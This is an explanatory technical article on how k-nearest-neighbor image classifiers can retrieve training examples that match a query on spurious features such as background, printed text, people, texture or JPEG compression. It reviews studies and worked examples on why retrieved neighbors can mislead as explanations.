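# When a classifier's nearest training examples match the query on the wrong feature

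## How a nearest-neighbor classifier picks its evidence

A k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) classifier labels a new input by finding the k training examples most similar to it and taking a vote among their labels. The method is much older than deep learning, and in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) count it among the most widely used techniques for learning from labeled data. Part of its appeal is that every answer comes with an explanation. If a program labels a tissue image as cancer, a pathologist can see why by looking at the stored images whose labels were counted.

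Two photographs can be similar because they show the same kind of bird, or because both have a bamboo thicket behind the bird. A kNN classifier reduces all such similarities to one distance per pair of images, and nobody can tell from the distance alone which similarity made it small. If that similarity has nothing to do with the label, the vote may be wrong, or right for a poor reason, and the retrieved examples look like evidence either way.

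### From encoder to vote

Modern kNN classifiers rarely compare raw inputs. They compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a previously trained neural network, the encoder, produces from the inputs. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, note that every encoder f brings a distance with it:

d(x, x′) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

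The distance between two images is the length of the difference between their embeddings. The encoder turned each image into 128 numbers and was trained, without labels, to tell each training image apart from all the others. In this kind of training, nobody specifies which similarities between images should count.

A nearest-neighbor classifier can work without an encoder. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) includes a kNN search that compares images directly as lists of 3,072 pixel values. Under Euclidean distance, two images are then close when they have similar colors in the same places, which is rarely what a label describes.

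In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used a typical procedure to build an encoder-based classifier. They take an existing encoder and keep its weights fixed. They run every labeled training image through it once and store each embedding with its label. The store doesn't need to include the images. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, the store is one large matrix. A query, meaning a new input that needs a label, goes through the same encoder, and a single matrix multiplication compares its embedding with every stored one. The k closest training examples are its neighbors.

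"Closest" usually refers to one of two measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, and then the choice makes no difference to the ranking, because for two such embeddings u and v

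‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and a larger cosine always goes with a smaller distance. Without the scaling the two measures can rank the same examples differently.

The vote comes last. Write N for the set of the query's k neighbors, yᵢ for the label of neighbor i and wᵢ for the weight of its vote. The total for a class c is

score(c) = Σ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = c], summed over all i in N

where 1[yᵢ = c] equals 1 if neighbor i has label c and 0 otherwise. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives the plain vote. In the weighted vote of Wu and colleagues,

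wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ)

where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the query and neighbor i, and τ, the temperature, sets how steeply influence falls off with distance. They used τ = 0.07 and k = 200. The formula has lasted: *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) applies it with the same temperature and k = 20 to a store of all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images.

At a temperature of 0.07, a neighbor's weight falls fairly steeply as its angle from the query grows. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) reports that a very close neighbor's vote counts about six times as much as that of one 30 degrees away (the formula gives 6.8 for a neighbor in exactly the query's direction). According to the same paper, steep weights don't fully protect the vote when some classes are much larger than others. If k is too large, the biggest classes fill the neighborhood and win because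 they have more neighbors voting.

Geirhos and colleagues compared several weightings on ImageNet with a large version of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. Copying the label of the single nearest neighbor gave 81.1% accuracy. The plain vote reached 83.2%, and the exponential weighting with τ = 0.07 reached 83.6%. Their own scheme, which weights each neighbor only by its rank, as 1/(2 + rank), also reached 83.6%. The older schemes lost accuracy as k grew because they gave distant neighbors too much weight, while the rank-based scheme's accuracy leveled off. The best and worst voting schemes differed by less than half a percentage point, so once the encoder is fixed, the outcome depends mostly on which examples enter the neighborhood.

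### Neighbors that decide and neighbors looked up afterwards

Given the encoder, the neighbors and their labels and weights fully explain the label a nearest-neighbor classifier assigns, and anyone can change them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that deleting a stored example removes its influence on every later vote, provided the encoder was not also trained on it. They also ran the ImageNet training images as queries against their own store, counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong label, and gave less weight to the images that did so often. Accuracy under the rank-based vote rose from 83.6% to 84.1%.

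Errors are just as traceable. When a kNN classifier predicts the wrong label, the neighbors with that label are responsible, so one can list them and check what else they have in common with the query. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) uses this property.

Unlike a nearest-neighbor classifier, an ordinary neural network does not use training examples when it classifies a query. Its last layer computes a score for each class from the embedding, using weights learned in training. A developer can still search the training set for the examples whose late-layer embeddings are nearest to the query's and show them to the user, but these neighbors are a proxy for a decision that the network made without them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys such arrangements, also known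 as twin systems because a retrieval system accompanies the network that it explains. It traces the choice of the last hidden layer to earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who wanted a distance that took the network's own processing into account.

How often the nearest neighbor's label matches the network's own answer varies with the data. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured this on 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories). On MNIST the two agreed for 96.2% of images at the network's first layer and 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10 agreement rose from 32.8% to 88.1%, so even at the last layer, about one photograph in eight had a nearest neighbor from a different class than the network chose.

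Yadav and Chaudhuri also tested whether the network's predictions depended on these examples. For each of 500 test images, they removed the k nearest neighbors from the training set, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the predicted label changed. On MNIST, at most 1% of labels changed. On CIFAR-10, about a fifth changed, and the number of neighbors removed made little difference (21.2% changed after removing one and 19.5% after removing twenty). This suggests that much of the change is ordinary variation between training runs, but they report no comparison with removing randomly chosen examples.

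In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) compared the effect of removing frequently retrieved neighbors from a text classifier's training data with that of removing random examples. Their network, a version of the language model BERT, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they removed the 10% of its 1,666 training examples that the neighbor search returned most often and retrained it, performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. Retrieved neighbors are therefore connected to what the network learned, at least in aggregate, but this result does not explain any particular answer.

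*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) requires, at minimum, that the most similar training example belong to the class the network predicts, and finds that some similarity measures fail this test. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) tests whether inputs that share a nearest neighbor also receive the same prediction. A kNN classifier with k = 1 passes both tests by construction. With a larger k it can fail them, because the single nearest neighbor may belong to a class that loses the vote.

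Some systems fall between the two types. Rajani and colleagues use the network's prediction when its confidence exceeds a threshold and a neighbor vote otherwise, so neighbors decide some predictions and only accompany others. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbors at every layer of a network and count those whose labels disagree with the prediction. The more there are, the weaker the prediction's support in the training data. They also offer the neighbors as explanations, because people can readily understand an image or a text. However, understanding a neighboring image doesn't explain why the encoder placed it close to the query.

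### Four kinds of neighbor

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and the query shows a duck standing in a meadow. The labeled concept, which is what the label stands for, is the type of bird. In the training data, most waterbirds have water behind them. Water is therefore a spurious feature, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but isn't part of the labeled concept. The confounder is the recorded variable behind the spurious feature, here a column that lists each photograph's background as land or water. With tissue images, the spurious feature might be a shade of pink, and the confounder would be the hospital whose laboratory stained the slide. Ducks in meadows form a minority group, a set of training examples in which the label and the spurious feature don't pair in the usual way. That group is very small in Waterbirds, the standard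 dataset for this problem.

Two letters describe each neighbor of a query. The first shows whether the neighbor's class is the same as the query's (S) or other (O), and the second shows whether its confounder is the same or other. For the duck in the meadow, an SS neighbor is another waterbird on land, an SO neighbor is a waterbird on water, an OS neighbor is a landbird on land, and an OO neighbor is a landbird on water. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, credit the scheme to de Jong and colleagues. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark for tissue-image encoders that uses this scheme.

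Grisi and colleagues treat only the SO and OS neighbors as informative. An SO neighbor shares the query's class but not its confounder value, so its closeness must come from something other than the confounder, probably the class. An OS neighbor shares the confounder value but not the class, so the class cannot explain its closeness. An SS neighbor shares both, so its closeness doesn't show which one is responsible, and an OO neighbor shares neither.

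The neighbors that vote are often uninformative SS ones. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 small tissue images from several hospitals, Grisi and colleagues found the first SO or OS neighbor at a median rank of about 149, while the vote used only the 11 nearest neighbors (k = 11). A typical query therefore had no informative neighbor among its voters. The vote was highly accurate for nearly every encoder they tested, but that accuracy mostly reflected matches on tissue and hospital together.

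### A two-feature example

A small invented case shows how the wrong neighbors come to be the nearest. Suppose an encoder registers just two things about a photograph: the class y, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background a, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The embedding is the pair

(αy, βa)

where the positive numbers α and β set how much room the encoder gives to the bird and to the background. Two photographs with different birds differ by 2α in the first coordinate, and two with different backgrounds differ by 2β in the second. Squaring and adding gives the distances.

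Let α = 1 and β = 2, so that the embedding weights the background twice as heavily as the bird. The duck in the meadow then has the embedding (1, −2).

| Neighbor | Stored photograph | Squared distance | With α = 1, β = 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | waterbird on land | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SO | waterbird on water | 4β² | 16 | −0.6 |
| OS | landbird on land | 4α² | 4 | 0.6 |
| OO | landbird on water | 4(α² + β²) | 20 | −1 |

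The squared distance from the duck is 4 for a landbird on land and 16 for a waterbird on water, so the landbird is closer. Cosine similarity gives the same order. The landbird on land has the embedding (−1, −2), and its dot product with the query's embedding is −1 + 4 = 3. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 5, gives a similarity of 0.6. For the waterbird on water, the dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 and the similarity is −0.6. In general, the OS neighbors come before the SO neighbors whenever β is larger than α.

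The result of the vote then depends on how many SS examples the store holds. Suppose it holds five waterbirds on land and thousands of landbirds on land, and k is 20. The neighbors are the five waterbirds and fifteen landbirds, so a plain vote labels the duck a landbird by 15 to 5. The exponential weights with τ = 0.07 would correct the label here, since one SS neighbor at similarity 1 outweighs about 300 OS neighbors at 0.6. With β = 10, the landbirds would still win, because the OS similarity rises to 0.98 and an SS vote is worth only 1.3 OS votes. Real embeddings also vary with pose, light and much else, so an SS neighbor is seldom at a distance of exactly zero. The waterbirds on water, which make up most of the waterbirds in the store, are not among the neighbors in any of these votes.

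The example also shows how neighbors looked up after a prediction can mislead. An ordinary network with this same embedding could have a last layer that uses only the first coordinate. It would label every bird correctly, whatever the background, but a neighbor search on its embedding would still return landbirds for the duck. Those landbirds caused the kNN classifier's error, but they would wrongly suggest that the ordinary network's predictions also depend on the background. How often real networks avoid the error this way has to be tested. De Jong and colleagues checked a standard linear classifier on tissue embeddings and found that it tended to fail on the same images that the kNN vote had mislabeled because of neighbors from the same hospital.

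A duck on a pond is a query from the majority. The store is full of waterbirds on water, so all twenty of the duck's neighbors are SS and the predicted label is correct. The neighbors would also be SS with α = 1 and β = 2, with those values swapped, or with β = 10. A user can therefore check the label, distance and weight of every vote and learn nothing about α and β. The neighbors of the duck in the meadow reveal a little more. If they include landbirds on land but no waterbirds on water, β must be larger than α, though the list does not show by how much. But the user would have to think of comparing backgrounds to notice this, and an actual encoder has hundreds of coordinates, none of them labeled "background".

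Barceló and colleagues describe this as a difference between a data perspective, which identifies the training examples that determined a label, and a feature perspective, which identifies the properties of the query that mattered. They consider it overly simplistic to call kNN classifiers self-explanatory just because the training examples behind a label can be identified. Finding the features that mattered takes separate work. In one of their examples, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 makes the classifier label it a 9. Those 13 pixels show what the original label depended on in a way that the nearest stored 4 does not. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a label is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of features grows, although their solvers handled problems with hundreds of features in under two minutes.

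When people aren't told why a classifier treats two cases as similar, they guess. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why it counts as similar. Users who do see a reason may have the wrong one. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model matched them by color when it relied on shape, because the pictures alone don't show which feature it used.

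## Images matched on background, texture, people or printed text

A researcher can learn which shared property made a neighbor similar to the query by tracing the similarity back to parts of the two images. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues did this for several widely used encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). They found pairs of images from the same class whose similarity came largely from printed text or from a person in the picture. They call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner.

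### From one similarity to pairs of regions

Their method, BiLRP, splits the similarity of two images into contributions from pairs of regions, with one region from each image. It starts from the dot product of the two embeddings,

s = Σₘ fₘ(x) · fₘ(x′)

where fₘ(x) is the m-th number in the embedding of image x. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one output number of a network and works backward through the layers. At each layer it divides the number among the neurons that produced it, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose LRP assigns the amount rᵢₘ of fₘ(x) to region i of the first image, and the amount r′ⱼₘ of fₘ(x′) to region j of the second. The contribution of this pair of regions is

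Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ rᵢₘ · r′ⱼₘ

If the amounts for each m add up to the m-th number of the embedding, the contributions of all pairs add up to s. There are many pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues leave out those with contributions near zero and draw the rest as lines from one image to the other.

With α = 1 for the bird and β = 2 for the background, the two-number embedding (αy, βa) from the earlier example gives two photographs of ducks in meadows a dot product of 1 + 4 = 5. If each number depends only on its own part of the image, BiLRP assigns 1 to the ducks and 4 to the meadows. With α and β swapped, the dot product is still 5, but the ducks contribute 4 and the meadows 1. Both encoders return the same SS neighbor at the same similarity, and only the BiLRP output differs. Cosine similarity divides every contribution by the lengths of the two embeddings, so the ducks' and meadows' shares stay the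 same.

BiLRP shows where two images match but not which property matched. A line between two truck doors could come from their color or their shape. Kauffmann and colleagues show selected pairs of images and do not count how many pairs in a dataset match on a spurious feature. To measure the consequences, they trained linear classifiers, not kNN classifiers, on the embeddings and compared accuracy across groups of images.

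### Printed text

In their medical case, Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. Its developers took CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match internet images with their accompanying texts, and trained it further on captioned radiology images. To imitate the first months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, Kauffmann's team merged two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 2,597 negative images, all taken at one hospital before the pandemic. The other, a public collection on GitHub, had 342 positive and 193 negative images from many sources.

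BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive X-rays to printed annotations on the images, not to the lungs. Every positive image came from GitHub, so any two of them share both a label and a source, and checking those would not have revealed the problem.

The classifier they trained on these embeddings was a linear support vector machine. Its score for a query x can take the form of a weighted sum of similarities to training images xᵢ,

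score(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · s(x, xᵢ) + b

which resembles a neighbor vote. The differences are that training sets the weights vᵢ and the constant b, and that distant images can vote too.

On 70 positive and 70 negative test images, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 88.6%. It labeled all 45 NIH images correctly. On the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it labeled 10 of the 25 negatives (40%) as positive. With so few images, the 40% rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%), but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the NIH images.

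LRP maps suggest that the classifier's negative labels depended on markings in the upper right corner of the X-rays, and these markings differ between the collections. About 94% of the training negatives came from NIH, so a GitHub negative without the NIH markings had little to move its score toward "negative". A two-dimensional map of the embeddings also grouped the X-rays more by collection than by diagnosis, with the GitHub negatives overlapping the positives. A kNN classifier on this encoder would therefore probably find many OS neighbors (X-rays from the same collection with the opposite diagnosis) for a GitHub negative.

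BiLRP exposed the problem without information about where each X-ray came from, though anyone who had that information could have found it by computing accuracy separately for each source. PubMedCLIP inherited its sensitivity to text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the team's Berlin institute, of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

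Prototype networks show such matches more directly. The best known, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a query with a small set of prototypes, each the embedding of a patch from a training image. It weights the similarities with learned weights to determine the label, and it shows the user the training patches. ProtoPNet thus works somewhat like a nearest-neighbor classifier that stores a few patches per class.

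In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet to separate COVID-positive X-rays from normal ones and tested it on two other collections. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.26. They then inspected the ten training images that activated each prototype most and marked the patches that showed annotations or traces of the imaging procedure. Several rounds of retraining the network to avoid such patches raised the F1 score to 0.54. Much of the first network's inaccuracy evidently came from relying on features that a person could see were irrelevant in those training images. *PiPViT* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that PIP-Net, a later prototype network, also relies on clinically irrelevant artifacts.

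CLIP is also sensitive to text in everyday photographs. Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a printed logo in the lower left corner. For one pair of these photographs, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to the logos. Kauffmann and colleagues examined the same pair with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on images alone to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and recolored versions of one image. With both encoders, the similarity came from the trucks.

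They then trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's eight truck classes and added a similar logo to all 400 test images, so that the logo no longer indicated the class. With CLIP's embeddings, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, a loss of only 18 images. The errors suggest that the logo was responsible, because 43 of the 78 mistakes on the altered images (55.1%) were other trucks labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Removing the parts of CLIP that respond most to text restored the accuracy.

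CLIP and encoders like SimCLR differ in training data as well as training method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed the difference in data by training a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder (which learns from images alone) with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. They then searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 under one encoder and below 0.5 under the other. The pairs that only CLIP placed close together shared a type of object or a piece of text. In a further test on images that each contained a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so changing the printed character moved CLIP's embeddings further apart than DINO's.

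### People in the picture

Many of ImageNet's fish photographs show someone holding the catch, and some species appear this way much more often than others. When BiLRP was applied to pairs of these photographs, it attributed their similarity mainly to the people, specifically to faces in CLIP and to bodies in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. In a network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels, more of the similarity came from the fish.

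Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 16 fish classes and used an object detector to find the test images that contained people. They reweighted the classes in this group so that a person's presence no longer favored particular species. The table gives the accuracies in percent for this test and the truck test.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
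|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

All four classifiers did worse on photographs with people than on the original test set, but three of them did no better on photographs without people. Only Barlow Twins had a drop in accuracy that was clearly specific to people, scoring 75.6% with them and 81.1% without. SimCLR's errors give some evidence that people affected it too. For both SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more than 70% of the errors on photographs with people were wrong assignments to the six classes that most often include people, such as coho and tench. The share was 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

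LRP also traced the labels from CLIP's classifier to faces, but that classifier was slightly more accurate on images with people than on images without them. A large contribution in an LRP map therefore doesn't establish that a feature causes errors. A kNN classifier might still do worse than a linear one on the same embeddings, as with the duck in the meadow, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this.

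People in an image can also cause a classifier to mislabel a clearly visible object. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, studied a version of CLIP further trained on ImageNet's labels. Their evidence concerns the classifier's predictions, not retrieved neighbors. The classifier correctly labeled all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When they asked the image generator for firemen and a peafowl, only 5.3% of the labels were correct, and 93.4% were "fire truck". For a Mexican hairless dog, correct labels fell from 47.5% to 0.9% when the dog was shown on the lap of a man reading a newspaper, and 36.6% of those pictures were labeled "crossword". The animal may be smaller or partly hidden in the more crowded scenes, which would explain some of the lost accuracy but not why so many labels moved to one particular wrong class.

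### Scene backgrounds

*Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (2020) compares the neighbors that several early encoders returned for photographs of birds. An encoder trained to put shuffled image tiles back in order tended to return birds in front of similarly cluttered backgrounds, and one trained to recognize how far an image had been rotated tended to return birds in the same pose. For an encoder trained with Wu and colleagues' method, the first and tenth neighbors roughly matched the species, but many of those in between were unrelated birds, whose labels a kNN classifier with k = 10 would also count.

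More recent encoders differ in how much they group images by surroundings. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compares DINO with its successor DINOv2 by looking for groups of images that one encoder places together and the other does not. On photographs of primates, the groups specific to DINO included siamangs on grass, various species behind fencing, and distant animals among branches. DINOv2's groups matched the type of primate more closely, and its group of siamangs included varied surroundings.

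An encoder that does better on one dataset does not necessarily do better on another. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) tests ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds and Spawrious, two datasets in which the usual pairing of class and background in the training images no longer holds in the test images. With one randomly chosen training image per class, DINOv2 averaged 68.1% accuracy on Spawrious and CLIP averaged 46.2%. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 averaged 57.1% and CLIP 71.9%. The results varied by about 4 to 9 points around these averages, less than the gap between the encoders on either dataset. These accuracies don't show which training images lay closest to each query.

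The training patches in prototype networks show what matched, and some contain no bird. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with two prototypes per class on five bird species. Its prototypes included branches for two of the species and sky for a third. After they rejected the branches for one species and retrained the network, it learned a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. They had chosen the five from a dataset of 200 species for their especially strong background effects, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) shows the problem outside that selection too, in ProtoPNet prototypes whose closest training patches lay off the bird until further training moved them onto it.

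Background matches may cause few errors on ordinary test sets. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi studied CLIP, which labeled each image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of class names, so no stored training images or neighbors were involved. They blocked groups of similar patches inside the network, one group at a time, and recorded how much the image's similarity to the class name fell. By this measure, the background caused only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between categories that look alike, such as chimpanzees and siamangs.

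They then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 different backgrounds each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Editing can also distort the object itself, so the background may not account for the whole loss. But the two results are compatible, because most ImageNet photographs show objects in their usual settings, where depending on the background helps or does no harm, as with the duck on the pond.

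### Texture and color

Texture was once the standard example of a feature that neural networks use but people overlook. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were strongly biased toward texture, although other groups found biases toward shape or color. The training examples an encoder returns also depend on how long it has been trained. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2021) reports that early in training, an image's nearest neighbors usually match it in color and texture, while later they tend to belong to similar classes.

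To find out which visual properties matter within a matched patch, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered images and measured the effect on their similarity to a prototype. They used a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. For each image they made five altered versions, with changes to hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. If g is the original similarity to a prototype and ĝ the similarity after the change, the importance of the altered property is

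φ = g − ĝ

They adjusted the strength of the changes so that each type moved the embeddings by the same average distance. Otherwise a property could have seemed important just because it had been changed more drastically.

The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes, hue most of all, and texture did not dominate. Saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. Several prototypes matched images on a property other than the one their picture suggested. One showed part of a spotted catbird and closely matched a patch from another species in a different color. The match came from the dotted texture, together with contrast and shape, and hue was unimportant, though a person might have expected green to matter. Another prototype showed webbed feet but matched red feet. A third showed a red eye but matched birds with black eyes, because the stripes around the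 eye counted for more than its color.

These properties are sometimes relevant to the label. Spots are part of the labeled concept when the label is "spotted catbird", and red feet may help identify a species. The same match on texture can be good evidence for one label and irrelevant to another, so a list of the properties an encoder uses is not enough to tell which neighbors are misleading.

For newer encoders, the closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' comparison of DINO and CLIP. The pairs that only DINO placed close together shared colors and visual styles, which suggests that matching on color is not limited to older convolutional networks. The evidence on texture is weaker. DINO separated images of simple repeating patterns, such as grids and dots, only slightly better than CLIP did, with an average similarity of 0.478 compared with 0.497. Both encoders were also trained on far less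 data than the public version of CLIP, which learned from 400 million images.

An encoder trained with language can also group images by something other than the object's category. On ImageNet's dog breeds, *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) finds a CLIP cluster of standing dogs from different breeds, while DINOv2 clusters the dogs by breed regardless of posture. Posture is irrelevant when the label is the breed, but a person could easily take two standing dogs for a sensible match.

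*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) deliberately adjusts CLIP's embeddings to emphasize breed or car model, color and lighting, pose, or background. It then shows each query's three nearest neighbors among 499 other images. Emphasizing background could bring in neighbors that showed a different kind of object from the query. Several car images were among the nearest neighbors whether the emphasis was on model, color or pose, so the same image can be a close match for different reasons. These examples are illustrations, and they don't show how often either result occurs.

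## Images matched on camera, compression or resizing

Image files carry traces of the camera that took the picture and the software that processed it. People usually can't see these traces, though they can find a logo, face or background that two photographs share if they know what to look for. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in the embeddings of 47 encoders. They compared encoders trained on ImageNet's labels, self-supervised encoders (such as DINOv2) that learn from images alone, and image-text encoders such as CLIP.

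### Traces of processing

Processing is easy to study because a researcher can apply it to any image. Ramos and colleagues made six JPEG versions of their images, using three quality settings with either full or reduced color resolution. JPEG compression shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, and at these settings the loss is often invisible. They also used three levels of sharpening, three image sizes and four interpolation methods, the formulas that compute new pixel values when a program resizes an image.

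For each type of processing, researchers applied a randomly chosen version to each training image, then trained a linear classifier to identify the version from the image's embedding. Because the choice was random, the subject of a photograph gave no clue. With the best image-text encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on JPEG compression, where guessing among six versions gives 16.7%, and on sharpening and resizing, where guessing gives 33.3%. Interpolation was harder to identify, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Traces of processing were generally weakest in self-supervised encoders.

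A trace that a classifier can detect may not affect which images are closest. In the two-number embedding (αy, βa) from the earlier example, let a stand for compression instead of background. If β is tiny, a linear classifier can still detect a as long as little else changes that coordinate, but differences in a add almost nothing to the distance between images.

The trace of an image's processing can also weaken inside a network. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet's labels. A linear classifier predicted how an image had been processed best from the third of the network's five blocks and less well from the later ones. A neighbor search on intermediate layers, as in Papernot and McDaniel's method, may therefore pick up more of the trace than a search on the final embedding.

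### Five training sets for one query

Ramos and colleagues tested whether the traces change votes by running a kNN classifier on ImageNet with k = 10 and on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, with k = 1. They used the same photographs throughout and varied only how they processed the training images relative to the query. The table lists their five setups. The brackets show the type of neighbor and its squared distance from the query in the two-number example, with two versions of each image. The last column shows the lead of the query's class, which is how much closer its images are to the query than the other class's images.

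| Setup | Images of the query's class | Images of other classes | Lead of the query's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | query's version (SS, 0) | query's version (OS, 4α²) | 4α² |
| All-diff | another version (SO, 4β²) | another version (OO, 4α² + 4β²) | 4α² |
| Pos-same | query's version (SS, 0) | another version (OO, 4α² + 4β²) | 4α² + 4β² |
| Neg-same | another version (SO, 4β²) | query's version (OS, 4α²) | 4α² − 4β² |
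| Uniform | random versions (SS and SO) | random versions (OS and OO) | 4α², comparing the closest of each |

All-same is the baseline, in which processing can neither help nor hurt. All-diff is the usual robustness test, where the query was processed in a way that none of the training images were. Pos-same measures how much the vote gains when the processing correlates with the correct label, and neg-same measures how much it loses when the processing correlates with the wrong ones. Uniform is the closest to an ordinary collection of images.

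As the table shows, all-diff barely matters because every training image moves away from the query by the same amount, 4β². Their order stays the same, and a plain vote depends only on the order. In neg-same, only the images of the correct class move away, so the other class's images become the nearest once β is larger than α. Some real classes are closer together than others, so even a weak trace can change the label when two classes look alike.

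The experiments followed this pattern. Accuracy was typically slightly below the baseline in all-diff and uniform, while pos-same and neg-same changed it considerably for some encoders and some kinds of processing. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and interpolation mostly had very little. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because self-supervised training alters images heavily, and retraining an image-text encoder with such alterations weakened the effect.

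Stojnić and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the difference in accuracy between pos-same and neg-same. For their ResNet50, which reached 78.2% with a kNN vote on the original images, the difference was 2.7 points for JPEG compression and 4.2 points for resizing. These differences are modest, but some other types of encoder are more sensitive.

Ramos and colleagues show the ten nearest neighbors of a single query for one of the most sensitive encoders, an image-text encoder with the ConvNeXt architecture. Four neighbors had the right class in all-same, eight in pos-same and two in neg-same. The same photographs were available in all-same and neg-same, and only their compression differed, but anyone looking only at the neg-same neighbors would try to explain the eight mistakes by what the photographs show.

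Ramos and colleagues call pos-same and neg-same extreme. Both require a separate training set for every query, which no real classifier has, though the researchers note that a particular query could still face such conditions. In an ordinary collection, the vote is less likely to go wrong because each class contains a mix of versions. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, so if six JPEG versions are equally common, more than 200 photographs of the query's class share its version, and the vote needs only ten. A class with a dozen stored images would have only about two in the query's version.

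Some real datasets come close to the extreme. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that many datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images contain natural photographs as JPEG files and generated pictures without compression. If someone saves a generated picture as a JPEG before posting it, it shares its format with all the natural images in such a dataset and none of the generated ones, which is the neg-same setup.

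*Fake or JPEG?* tests an ordinary ResNet50 detector, which doesn't use nearest neighbors, trained on GenImage, one of these datasets. Compressing a generated picture made the detector considerably more likely to label it natural. Natural photographs of faces were also labeled natural more often the more strongly they were compressed. The loss of traces left by the image generator could explain the first result but not the second, because natural photographs have no such traces.

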